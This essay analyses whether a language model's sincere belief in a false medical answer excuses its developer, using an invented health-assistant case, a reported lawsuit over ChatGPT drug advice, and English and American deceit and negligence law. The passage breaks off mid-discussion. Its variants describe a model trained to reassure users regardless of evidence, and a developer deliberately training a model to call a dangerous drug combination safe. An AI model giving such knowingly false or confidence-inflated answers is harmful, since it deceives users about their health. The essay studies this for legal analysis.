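# When a language model sincerely believes a falsehood: does honest error clear the developer or show negligence?

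## The honest-error defence and the terms it uses

In the honest-error defence, a developer whose AI system has given someone false information accepts that the statement was false but argues that the model represented it as true. Lying is usually understood as stating something one does not believe. If the model believed its statement, nobody lied, and a legal claim based on deception ought to fail. The injured person might still have a claim about how the developer trained the model, but this is uncertain. That question involves both AI research into what models represent as true and tort law, the part of private law under which people seek compensation for wrongs outside contract. Very few cases about AI liability have reached the courts, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, so most of the reasoning applies established rules to hypothetical facts.

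### An invented case

In an invented case, a company trains a language model and offers it to the public as a health assistant. The company is therefore both the developer (the party that trains the model) and the deployer (the party that offers it to users in a product). A woman who takes one prescription medicine asks whether she can add a second, and the assistant wrongly answers that the two are safe together. She takes both and suffers a lasting injury. Engineers later ask the model the same question many times, in neutral wording and from different angles, and the answer stays the same.

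How the model came to give that answer differs between four variants:

- Variant A: the developer fine-tuned the model on a drug reference set that had gone out of date. A newer edition listed the interaction.
- Variant B: the people who rated the model's draft answers preferred reassuring ones, and the developer trained the model towards what they preferred.
- Variant C: the developer knew that the combination was dangerous and trained the model on purpose to treat it as safe, because it had a stake in sales of the second medicine.
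- Variant D: the best medical sources of the time were themselves wrong. Nobody had yet discovered the interaction.

The user reads the same sentence in all four variants and comes to the same harm.

CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) describes a suit with similar facts, brought by the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died in May 2025 after combining Xanax, alcohol and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take the Xanax for nausea that the kratom had caused. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. No court had ruled on the allegations when the report appeared. As CNA summarises it, the complaint alleges that the company rushed the model's launch, skipped safety tests and failed to warn,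 and it doesn't mention what the model believed. Many people are exposed to errors of this kind, since by OpenAI's count 40 million users ask ChatGPT about health every day.

The four variants involve different stages of training. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the numbers inside that function, using an enormous body of writing, until it predicts well how a passage continues. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, this material includes much of the text on the internet. The model therefore trains on the internet's mistakes too. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, mention that GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, would repeat the superstition that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Fine-tuning is further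 training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with exemplary answers. With preference feedback, people or automated graders rate answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score higher. Variant A goes wrong in fine-tuning and variant B in preference feedback. The developer in variant C could use either. In variant D the error may run through every stage, because the sources themselves contain it.

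### Truthful, honest and undeluded

"Honest" and "truthful" are near-synonyms in everyday English, and much of the appeal of the honest-error defence comes from sliding between them. Evans and colleagues separate them with three formulas, in which $S$ stands for any statement:

$$\text{Truthful} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is\_true}(S))$$

$$\text{Undeluded} := \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is\_true}(S))$$

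$$\text{Honest} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

A truthful system states only what is true, and an undeluded system believes only what is true. An honest system states only what it believes, whether or not those beliefs are true.

Now let $S$ be "these two medicines are safe together", and suppose the health assistant states and believes $S$, but $S$ is false. The assistant satisfies the formula for honesty but not the one for truthfulness, because it has stated something untrue. An honest system can therefore state a falsehood whenever it has a false belief to report. A stated falsehood is a sincere falsehood if the model believes it, and a knowing falsehood if the model believes it to be false.

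The formulas also imply that a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. An honest system that states a falsehood must therefore be deluded. So a developer who insists that the model was sincere admits that it held a false belief about medicine, and models acquire their beliefs in training, which the developer carried out.

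Evans and colleagues call a system "truthful" if it states falsehoods only rarely, because hardly any system that says much could avoid every error. They call a system "honest" only if it never states what it disbelieves. A health assistant could therefore be truthful in this sense and still give a wrong answer that injures someone. The honest-error defence requires only that the model believed that particular answer, so the developer does not need to prove that the model is always honest.

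### What it means for a model to believe something

The honest-error defence assumes that a model can have beliefs. Evans and colleagues doubted in 2021 whether one could ascribe any to GPT-3, though they expected the practice to become useful as systems grew more sophisticated. They did not commit to a method for ascribing beliefs, but they gave two criteria for a good one. The beliefs it ascribes should predict what the system does when it acts competently, and they should correspond naturally to the computations that cause the behaviour. The first criterion covers only competent behaviour so that no belief is needed to explain random output from a malfunctioning system. "Model belief" in this sense means a stable internal treatment of a statement as true, which observers infer from neutral answers, consistency and internal activity. The term does not imply consciousness.

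The criterion of prediction now has some experimental support. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, standing for a degree of belief, could account for a model's answers to many differently worded questions about the same uncertain fact. One of their three settings was medical: should a given patient have a test for chronic kidney disease? (The others were games of Werewolf, in which players must work out who holds a hidden role, and forecasts of social science experiments.) In each setting they took 500 cases and asked for 16 different outputs on each. Some questions asked for a probability, some for a yes-or-no decision, and some set out a bet or told the model how to weigh a missed case against a false alarm. For the yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

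$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where $z$, between 0 and 1, is the inferred degree of belief, $a_j = 1$ means that the model chooses "yes" on question $j$, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ belong to the question and stay fixed from case to case. Only $z$ changes with the patient. A model whose answers had no common source would fit this badly, because one number per case could not reproduce them all.

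Smolin and Wilder then inferred $z$ from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. They also found that the probabilities capable models state outright are a fairly good measure of their underlying beliefs.

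To apply the test to the health assistant, researchers would ask it for the probability that the two medicines are safe together, whether a pharmacist should stop the prescription, and whether to accept a bet on the outcome. If one number predicts all the answers, talk of belief is justified. The test does not carry over exactly, because the experiments dealt with uncertain facts about particular cases, whereas the safety of a drug combination is a general fact that the model has either absorbed or not. Smolin and Wilder also examined only outputs, so their work does not address the criterion about internal computations. Testing that criterion requires tools such as truth probes, which are classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true.

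A model's training history can also be evidence that it sincerely believed a statement. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a training-instilled belief when the model is known to achieve low loss (few prediction errors) on a training corpus where it could do so only by internalising the statement as true. Variants A and C may well meet that definition. But to prove sincerity this way, the developer would have to produce the training data, which in variant A is an out-of-date drug reference and also the claimant's best exhibit.

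Variant B is harder to classify because ratings that favour reassurance may change what the model believes about the medicines, or may only teach it to reassure people despite what it believes. In the second case, the model would tell an anxious user one thing and give a different answer under neutral questioning, so its reassurance would be a knowing falsehood. In this invented case, the engineers ruled that out by getting the same answer with neutral wording, but with a real model someone would have to check.

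### The defence, step by step

Set out in full, the honest-error defence has five steps:

1. The statement was false.
2. The model believed it.
3. Deception requires disbelief in the statement, or indifference to whether it is true.
4. So there was no deception.
5. So nobody is at fault.

The developer concedes step 1, and step 2 is a question of evidence. Step 3 follows the English tort of deceit, the civil wrong of making a false statement without believing it to be true, on which another person relies to their loss. Recklessness, meaning indifference to whether the statement is true, is also enough for deceit, but carelessness is not. English lawyers trace this distinction to *Derry v Peek* (1889). Evans and colleagues instead define an AI "lie" without reference to belief, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth. A sincere model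 could lie in that sense, and variants B and C might both do so. But their definition is a proposal for governing AI, and a claimant in deceit today has to meet the older test.

There is a gap between steps 3 and 4 because step 3 does not specify whose disbelief counts. The developer in variant C knew the truth, and it would be odd if it could clear itself by making sure that its model did not. Evans and colleagues describe a less deliberate route to the same result, "strategic delusion", in which training that rewards both honesty and a false statement leads a system to believe the falsehood. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, addressed the question in a legal statement on liability for AI harms. In the passage that Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes, deceit depends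 on whether the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and the test does not include the model's state of mind.

The dispute is over step 5, because people can be at fault through carelessness even if no one deceived anybody. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that where liability depends on intention, using an AI system that has none might shield everyone involved. They would hold the people behind the system to objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done. Ramakrishnan, writing about American law, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for tort claims over the development and release of such models. The UK statement takes a similar view for England. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it focuses on "careless acts that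 permitted the output", such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than on the output itself. The statement does not bind any court, and Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that supported it, adds that it is neither a treatise nor legal advice. Still, practising barristers drafted it, and courts have cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

Negligence, in outline, has four elements, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out with reference to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case behind the modern English duty of care. For the injured user they come to this:

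- Duty: the developer owed her reasonable care over what its assistant told people about medicines.
- Breach: its conduct in training, testing or releasing the model fell below that standard.
- Causation: the failure led to the false answer, and the false answer led to her injury, which was of a foreseeable kind.
- Damage: she suffered harm that the law compensates.

(The "negligent falsehood" of Evans and colleagues is something else: a standard for judging an AI system's statements, which does not require proof of these four elements.)

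None of the elements refers to what the model believed. The model is equally sincere in variants A and D. In variant A, a claimant can ask why the developer used an old reference set when a newer one listed the interaction, and how much work it would have taken to check. In variant D, the developer had no better source to use, and a claim would probably fail because there was no breach. The developer in variant D avoids liability because it took reasonable care. The model's sincerity cannot be the reason, or the developer in variant A would avoid liability too.

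A developer that took every care could still be liable under a rule of strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Such rules currently offer little in the health assistant's case. In England the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but Whittaker reports that it currently covers AI only when it is built into physical goods, and the assistant is only software. In the United States the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit, has drafted a model bill for state legislatures that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which a single drug injury presumably is not. The bill would also bar a defendant from arguing that the model acted autonomously or possessed "intelligence, understanding, or intent". California already has a narrower rule, cited by Nelson's parents in their complaint, that bars an AI company from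 defending itself by claiming that its chatbot caused the harm autonomously. A Californian court might have to decide whether this rule also covers a plea that the model sincerely believed its answer, which is not quite the same as a plea that it acted on its own.

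## What honest belief excuses in law

The third step of the honest-error defence, that deception requires disbelief or indifference, is correct in English law. The rule comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Derry v. Peek* (1889), in which five company directors escaped liability for a false statement because they had believed it. But the judges limited that excuse, and over the next eighty years Parliament and the courts created other claims that honest belief alone does not defeat.

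### The tramway prospectus

In 1882 Parliament passed an Act that allowed a company to build tramways in Plymouth and Devonport. The company could use animal power, or steam if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented. In February 1883 the directors issued a prospectus inviting the public to buy shares. They wrote that the Act gave the company "the right to use steam or mechanical motive power" instead of horses, and that they expected this to save a lot on running costs. They didn't mention that the Board had to consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused to allow steam except on certain parts of the line, the company went into liquidation, and in 1885 Peek sued five of the directors for deceit.

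All five testified about what they had believed. Wilde, a barrister who was also a director of a London tramway company, knew that the company needed consent. He thought the Board had in effect given it, because it had seen the plans, including the use of steam, and had not objected. Pethick thought the Board could ask for alterations but could not refuse once the company had made them. Moore had understood from the company's solicitors that everything was in order. Wakefield presumed that consent would follow from the Act. Derry knew of the requirement but had not thought of it when the prospectus went out. They were wrong, because the Board had complete discretion.

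The trial judge, Stirling J, watched them give evidence, believed them and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision without finding that anyone had lied. Cotton LJ held that a person who makes a false statement "recklessly" is liable in deceit, which he took to mean without any reasonable ground for believing it. Lopes LJ said more bluntly that a false statement the speaker believes without any reasonable ground is enough for deceit.

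The House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Herschell, who gave the leading speech, went through a century of cases and found no support for the Court of Appeal's test before 1867. He thought that Cotton LJ had run together two kinds of carelessness. Some people do not care whether what they say is true, and they have no real belief in it. Others take too little care in finding out, and end up sincerely believing something false. Only the former commit fraud. On Lord Herschell's account, a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it:

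1. knowingly;
2. without belief in its truth; or
3. recklessly, careless whether it is true or false.

He regarded the third limb as an instance of the second, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true can't really believe it. Honest belief therefore rules out all three. Motive is irrelevant once a claimant has proved fraud, so a doctor who lies to comfort a patient can't use that motive as a defence.

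Lord Bramwell addressed a difficulty that the other judges mostly passed over. The directors had known about the consent requirement, so in one sense they knew that the statement was untrue. He answered that people can know a fact without having it in mind when they speak. Similarly, a language model can have learned about a drug interaction from one document and still give the wrong answer when a question resembles a different document. On Lord Bramwell's reasoning, the wrong answer would not be a lie. But it would hardly be a model belief either, because a model belief has to be stable across different wordings, and a developer who pleads honest error needs the model to have believed its answer.

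### When a baseless belief is evidence of no belief

In the law of deceit, Lord Herschell treated the reasonableness of a belief as evidence of whether the speaker had held it, though it was no longer part of the definition of fraud. A court does not have to take a director's word for what he believed. Lord Herschell thought some alleged beliefs would be so unfounded that this alone would convince a court that nobody had held them. He added that a person who had "shut his eyes to the facts", or deliberately avoided asking about them, had no honest belief and was as fraudulent as someone who had lied.

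Lord Herschell then applied this to the directors. Four of them had improperly taken money from the company's promoters, which inclined him to treat them severely. But another director, Wilde, had taken none and had agreed to the same statement. A General Hutchinson, who plainly knew the terms of the special Act, had also written in a report to the Board of Trade that the Act gave the company authority to use mechanical power over its whole system. Lord Herschell concluded that a reasonable man in the directors' position might well have believed what they said they believed.

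This way of testing belief relies on what he called "our own experience of the ways of men". People seldom hold firm beliefs about their own business without a reason, so a claim to hold a baseless belief is suspicious. The inference is much weaker for a language model, which can acquire a belief from training examples that no informed person would believe. An absurd answer from the health assistant would be poor evidence that the model disbelieved it.

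Courts can draw the same inference about the people who trained the model as they could have drawn in 1889. If nobody at the developer in variant A knew that the drug reference had a newer edition, the developer was careless. If a manager knew about the newer edition and told the team not to open it because it might delay the launch, a court could find that he had shut his eyes to the facts, and variant A would begin to look like fraud.

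### Belief, no belief and indifference

A developer who relies on honest error has to show more than that the model did not know its answer was false. If a court examined the model's state of mind, as this defence invites it to, engineers might find that the model treats "these two medicines are safe together" as true, in which case its falsehood was sincere. They might instead find that it has no settled view. Asked twenty times in neutral wording, it might answer "safe" eleven times and "unsafe" nine, even though it gave the user a flat assurance. Or they might find that the model reassures people whatever its estimate of safety, because training has rewarded reassurance.

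The flat assurance from a model with no settled view is a guess stated as fact. It falls under Lord Herschell's second limb, and the reassurance that ignores the evidence falls under his third. Neither statement expresses an honest belief, even though the model didn't believe it was false. Many confident errors by language models may be guesses stated as fact, and for those the honest-error defence fails at its second step.

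Judges had already dealt with human guesses by 1889, when Lord Herschell relied on *Evans v Edmonds* (1853). In that case, Maule J reasoned that a man who asserts a fact he knows nothing about warrants that he believes it. Listeners assume that a speaker believes what he tells them, so a speaker with no belief either way misleads them about what he believes, even if the fact turns out to be true.

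Lord Herschell added that the speaker must be conscious of not knowing. Otherwise everyone who made an innocent mistake would be guilty, because everyone who is mistaken is ignorant of the truth. Whether a model could meet this condition depends partly on whether it can report its uncertainty, which capable models largely could in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. If the health assistant would have put the chance of safety at one half when asked, its uncertainty was available to it in some usable form, and its unqualified answer looks more like a conscious guess than an innocent mistake. The comparison is harder to make for a weaker model that cannot report its uncertainty.

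Cases of partial belief are more difficult. In *Haycraft v Creasy* (1801), which Lord Herschell also discussed, the defendant had assured a trader "of my own knowledge" that a certain Miss R could safely be given credit. He believed this without knowing it. Lord Kenyon thought this was fraud, because the defendant had claimed knowledge he lacked. The other judges treated the defendant's words as a strong expression of honest opinion, and he won.

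American law is now closer to Lord Kenyon's view. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners. It doesn't bind courts, but they often adopt it. Under section 526 a misrepresentation is fraudulent if the maker:

- knows or believes that the matter is not as he represents it to be;
- does not have the confidence in its accuracy that he states or implies; or
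- knows that he does not have the basis for it that he states or implies.

If the health assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the combination being safe and tells the user that it is safe, it believes the statement in the weak sense that it thinks the statement is more likely true than false. It is unclear whether an English court would call that honest belief in a person. A human adviser who did the same in the United States would fall under the second item in the list, because he would have implied much more confidence than he had. The third item would cover an adviser who wrote that "clinical studies confirm this" when he knew of none.

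### How Parliament and the courts filled the gap

Peek lost money because of a false statement and recovered nothing. Lord Herschell reached this result "with some reluctance". He saw a good case for making directors liable when they failed to take reasonable care, but thought Parliament should make that change.

Parliament did so the following year with the Directors Liability Act 1890. Directors and promoters now had to compensate anyone who lost money by subscribing for shares in reliance on an untrue statement in a prospectus. To avoid liability, they had to prove that they had believed the statement until the company allotted the shares and that they had reasonable grounds to believe it. Honest belief was no longer enough, and the burden of proof had moved to the person who made the statement. The Spectator of 2 August 1890 called this the Bill's most important clause. The tramway directors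 might have avoided liability under the Act, since the trial judge had thought their grounds reasonable, although the Court of Appeal had not.

Statements that directors took from experts were more contentious. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Bill as it stood on 5 August 1890 required a director who published an expert's false report to prove that he had reasonable ground to think the expert competent. Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, wanted to remove this requirement. He argued that a director who quotes a valuer only tells investors what the valuer wrote, and they can judge the valuer for themselves. Lord Herschell replied that the change would reward incompetence. A loose, favourable report would help to sell the shares, and the director who commissioned it would run no more risk than one who had gone to the best valuer in the country. Lord Bramwell, who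 had spoken strongly for the tramway directors, agreed with Herschell because a promoter could go from expert to expert until one gave the opinion he wanted. Lord Morris worried that no young expert would find work. The Act as passed was a compromise, under which a director was liable for an expert's false report if the investor proved that the director had no reasonable ground to think the expert competent.

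Developers are often in the same position as these directors. The developer in variant A did not write the drug reference, and might say it was entitled to trust the publisher. Lord Herschell's reply applies almost unchanged, because a developer that never has to justify its choice of sources has a strong incentive to pick the cheapest.

The 1890 Act covered only prospectuses. Elsewhere, lawyers generally took *Derry v. Peek* to mean that an honest but careless statement gave no claim for financial loss unless the parties had a contract or a fiduciary relationship, such as that between trustee and beneficiary. This lasted until *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). Hedley Byrne was an advertising agency that had to pay for advertising space itself if its client, Easipower, could not. It asked its bank to find out whether Easipower was good for £8,000 to £9,000. Easipower's bank, Heller, replied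 that the company was "considered good for its normal business engagements", but disclaimed responsibility for the reference. Easipower then had an overdraft at Heller of more than £53,000, and its parent company was in liquidation. When Easipower failed too, the agency lost about £17,000.

The agency originally alleged fraud. Campbell's *The Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* reconstructs the trial from the transcript of the judgment, found among the House of Lords case papers. The agency dropped the fraud allegation at trial, apparently on the first morning. McNair J accepted "without reservation" that the bank had been honest, but found it negligent because it hadn't made plain how guarded the reference was meant to be. He dismissed the claim only because earlier decisions obliged him to hold that the bank owed no duty of care. By the time the case reached the House of Lords,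 the bank's honesty was no longer in dispute and the claim had moved from fraud to negligence, as an AI claim might after a successful plea of honest error.

The bank won there too, but because of its disclaimer. The law lords accepted that without one, an honest but careless statement could make the speaker liable if there was a "special relationship" between speaker and listener. For Lord Reid, such a relationship existed when the listener reasonably trusted the speaker to take care and the speaker knew or ought to have known it. According to *Liability in Negligence for Statement*, a case note Fitzgerald wrote soon afterwards, the law lords reasoned that the House had laid down no law about negligence in *Derry v. Peek* in 1889, because Peek's lawyers had pleaded and argued only fraud. Fitzgerald thought this completely overturned the accepted reading of that case, and it is hard to disagree,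 since lawyers had followed that reading for seventy years.

Campbell argues that Heller wasn't even careless, since it had given a brief, free reference of the usual kind. If he is right, the leading case on careless statements involved neither carelessness nor liability. Courts still follow it. In the UK Supreme Court's *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), a solicitor had emailed a lender to say that her client was repaying its whole loan, when it was repaying only part. The lender gave up its security and lost almost £370,000. Lord Wilson called the email an act of gross carelessness, and the solicitor could not explain it. She won because she had owed the lender no duty of care, so the court did not need to find out what she had believed when she wrote it.

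The user of the health assistant suffered a physical injury, whereas *Hedley Byrne* mattered mainly in claims for financial loss. Even the bank's counsel in that case, who argued for the narrowest possible rule, accepted that a duty to take care over words could arise where the loss resulted from physical damage.

Honesty may still be enough to avoid liability in one kind of negligence case. In the Privy Council's *Mutual Life and Citizens' Assurance Company Ltd v Evatt*, an appeal from Australia, an insurance company had answered an inquiry about an investment. The majority held that the company owed the inquirer only an honest answer, because giving such advice was not part of its business and it had claimed no skill in it. Lord Reid and Lord Morris, who had both sat in *Hedley Byrne*, dissented, and English courts have since tended to prefer their view. The developer of a general chatbot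 might cite the majority, but a company that markets a health assistant would find that difficult because it presents the product as able to answer medical questions.

Parliament went further for statements that lead to a contract. Under section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, a person who loses money because the other party's false statement led him into a contract can recover damages if that party would have been liable had the statement been fraudulent. The other party avoids liability only by proving that he believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, up to the time of the contract. This defence resembles the 1890 one, but the rule applies to almost any contracting party in England and Wales. The claimant doesn't have to establish a special relationship or prove carelessness.

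The subsection would not help the injured user with the assistant's answer, because the answer did not lead her into a contract with the developer. It could help a clinic that licensed the assistant after the developer's sales chatbot had told it, falsely, that pharmacists had checked every answer. Assuming that a court treated the chatbot's words as the developer's, the developer would have to prove reasonable grounds for the claim, and evidence that the chatbot sincerely believed it would not supply them. (Consumers who have a right to redress for the same conduct under regulations of 2008 on unfair trading cannot also claim damages under section 2.)

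American courts developed a rule similar to the one in *Hedley Byrne*. Section 552 of the Restatement applies to a person who, in the course of business, supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. If he failed to use reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it, he is liable for the financial loss of those who justifiably rely on it. Section 311 covers information given negligently that leads to physical harm, and would fit the drug injury more naturally.

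The history of honest belief only partly supports Dickinson's argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that long-established general principles, such as those of tort and contract, can deal with new technology such as AI better than statutes written for it. The courts did produce a general rule about careless statements, but not until the 1960s. Until then, investors who lost money depended on a statute written for company prospectuses.

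### The effect of honest belief on each claim

The table compares the claims someone might bring over a false statement. "Belief" refers to what the person or company being sued believed. The entries describe American law, except for deceit and negligent misstatement, where English and American law are broadly similar.

| Claim | State of mind the claimant must prove | Effect of proving honest belief |
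|---|---|---|
| Deceit | Knowledge of falsity, lack of belief, or indifference to the truth | Defeats the claim in England; in the United States the speaker must also have had the confidence and the basis that he implied |
| Negligent misstatement | None; the claimant proves a duty and a lack of reasonable care | No defence by itself, though the grounds for the belief may show that the speaker took care |
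| Defamation of a private figure | Usually at least negligence about the truth | No defence if the belief was careless; may limit the damages |
| Defamation of a public figure | Knowledge of falsity, or reckless disregard of whether the statement was false | Defeats the claim |
| Unfair or deceptive trade practices | Usually none under federal law; state laws vary | No defence to a federal finding of deception; may reduce penalties |
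| Strict product liability | None | No defence |

In defamation, a claim over a false statement that damages someone's reputation, the fault required depends on who the claimant is. The US Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a public official must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and has little to do with spite. The court later extended the rule to other public figures. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) it held that a publisher is reckless only if he in fact had serious doubts about the truth. The court added, much as Lord Herschell had, that a publisher cannot win simply by swearing that he believed a story he had made up or one that was wildly improbable. For private figures, *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) let states choose a lower standard as long as they required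 some fault, and most chose negligence. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court applied both actual malice and negligence to a false statement by ChatGPT and found for OpenAI under each.

English defamation law, by contrast, can hold a publisher liable for a false and damaging statement even if the publisher believed it and took care over it. Belief matters in particular defences, such as the one in section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 for publishers who reasonably believed that publishing a statement on a matter of public interest was in the public interest.

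The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against a business whose statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the business meant to mislead. Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act and have to use state laws, some of which require proof of knowledge or intent for certain claims or for extra damages.

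Under strict product liability, the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective. For defects of design or warning, many American courts now ask whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm, which is close to a negligence test. Whether software, or the information in an answer, counts as a product is still contested in the United States. The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles the question for software by treating it as a product.

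### What a defendant gains when deceit fails

A developer benefits considerably from defeating a deceit claim, even if it still faces a negligence claim, because the remedies differ in four main ways.

The claimant may recover less for negligence than for fraud. In *Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996), a lie about rival bidders led a firm to buy shares in the electronics company Ferranti at 82.25p each, when the market price was about 78p. Ferranti then turned out to be the victim of a large, unrelated fraud, and the shares collapsed. The Court of Appeal allowed the buyer only the difference between the two prices, about £1.2 million. The House of Lords allowed it more than £10 million, because a fraudster must pay for all the loss that flows directly from the transaction, even if it was unforeseeable. In negligence the loss must be of a foreseeable kind, and someone who carelessly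 supplies information is usually liable only for the consequences of its being wrong. If the user's second medicine came from a contaminated batch, and the contamination injured her rather than the interaction, a careless developer would probably not be liable, because the contamination had nothing to do with what made the answer false. A fraudulent developer might be, since she would not have taken the medicine without the lie.

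Section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967* is an exception. It refers to the liability the maker of a statement would have had if the statement had been fraudulent, so the Court of Appeal held in *Royscot Trust v Rogerson* (1991) that damages follow the rules for fraud, according to a note reproduced by PacLII, a Pacific legal database. Brown and Chandler, in *Deceit, Damages and the Misrepresentation Act 1967, s. 2(1)*, call this a "fiction of fraud" and argue that, combined with the reversed burden of proof, it makes actions in deceit virtually redundant where the parties have a contract. The law lords in *Smith New Court* noted the criticism of *Royscot* and left open whether it was right. While *Royscot* stands, a developer facing the misled clinic gains little on damages by proving that it was honest but careless.

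A careless claimant also recovers less in negligence. Suppose the user's injury is worth £100,000 and a court holds her 30 per cent responsible because she ignored a warning on the packet. She would receive £70,000 in negligence but the full sum in deceit, because the House of Lords held in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002) that a fraudster cannot have damages reduced for the victim's own fault. The bank in that case had paid out on a shipping document with a false date, and was itself at fault because it had misled another bank about when it received the papers.

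Disclaimers are more useful against negligence than against fraud. Heller won *Hedley Byrne* because of a disclaimer. In *HIH Casualty v Chase Manhattan Bank* (2003), insurers of film finance had agreed to terms under which the bank was not liable for information that others provided. The House of Lords held that these terms protected the bank from liability for its broker's negligent misstatements, but not for fraudulent ones. Lord Bingham added that no party can exclude liability for its own fraud in bringing about a contract.

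Businesses have long tried to disclaim liability. In March 1891, seven months after the Directors Liability Act, an MP asked about prospectuses that required applicants for shares to waive all their rights to compensation under it. The Attorney General replied, according to Hansard, that he had seen none but thought it quite possible that they existed. Modern statutes restrict such terms. Under section 3 of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, a business that relies on a term excluding liability for misrepresentation must show that the term is reasonable, and a separate fairness test applies to consumer contracts. A disclaimer would protect the health assistant's developer even less, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a trader from excluding liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A notice that the assistant is no substitute for a doctor might still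 count as a warning, and so affect whether the developer or the user took reasonable care.

Finally, a merely negligent defendant is much less likely to pay punitive damages, which courts award to punish rather than to compensate. In California, where the parents of Sam Nelson are suing OpenAI, a claimant must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. Carelessness isn't enough, but malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so a developer that knew of a danger and released the model anyway could still have to pay punitive damages. English courts rarely award them, but under *Rookes v Barnard* (1964) they may do so, among other situations, where the defendant calculated that its profit from the wrong would exceed the compensation it might have to pay. The developer in variant C, which taught its model a falsehood to protect its stake in the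 second medicine, could well fit that description.

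## Whose belief counts, the model's or the developer's

The directors in *Derry v. Peek* issued the false statement themselves, so the judges had only one set of beliefs to examine. With a language model there are two sets, the model's when it produced the sentence and those of the people who trained it. The honest-error defence assumes that the model's belief can be treated as the company's.

One way to test this assumption is to vary the model's belief and the developer's knowledge separately. The model either believes its statement or disbelieves it. The developer either knew that the statement was false, should have known, or could not have known. If the assumption were correct, the injured user's claims would depend on whether the model believed its statement.

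| | Developer knew | Developer ought to have known | Developer could not have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model believes the statement | Variant C: deceit, if the developer meant the model to say it or knew that it did; otherwise negligence at most | Variants A and B: negligence | Variant D: neither |
| Model disbelieves the statement | Deceit or negligence, on the same condition | Negligence | Probably neither |

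The claims are the same in both rows and differ only between columns. Variant B belongs in the middle column only if a careful developer would have noticed what its raters preferred, which the facts given don't settle. If the ratings had instead taught the model to reassure people despite believing otherwise, variant B would move to the lower row, and the claim would still be negligence.

The model's belief can still matter as evidence. Suppose the model in variant D had inferred the undiscovered interaction from raw patient data but kept repeating the textbooks. A claimant could argue that the developer should have known after all, because a truth probe might have detected the model's disbelief. Her case would then move one column to the left. If the model is sincere, she can't make that argument, but that does not show that the developer was honest or careful.

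### An honest agent and a principal who knows

The condition in the "knew" column comes from cases about human agents. In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Sometimes the principal knows a fact that makes the agent's honest statement false.

In *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), Cornfoot employed an agent to let a furnished house. Fowke, a prospective tenant, asked whether there was anything objectionable about it, and the agent said there was not. The house next door was a brothel, which Cornfoot knew but the agent didn't. When Fowke found out, he refused to move in. Cornfoot sued him for breaking the agreement, and Fowke pleaded fraud. Most of the judges rejected the plea because the agent had believed what he said, and Cornfoot had neither told him to say it nor known that he had.

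Two years later another court took the opposite view in *Fuller v Wilson*. An appeal court set that decision aside because the buyer had not relied on the false statement, and left the point about agents open. The dispute lasted more than a century, until the Court of Appeal decided *Armstrong v Strain* in 1952.

Strain engaged a firm of estate agents to sell his bungalow. Skinner, a partner in the firm, told Mr and Mrs Armstrong that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. They bought it for £2,400, and cracks soon appeared. The building had subsided four times before, and according to the expert evidence it was not fit to secure a loan. Strain knew facts that made Skinner's assurance false, but he had not authorised it and did not know that Skinner was giving it. The trial judge thought Skinner had been rash but not dishonest.

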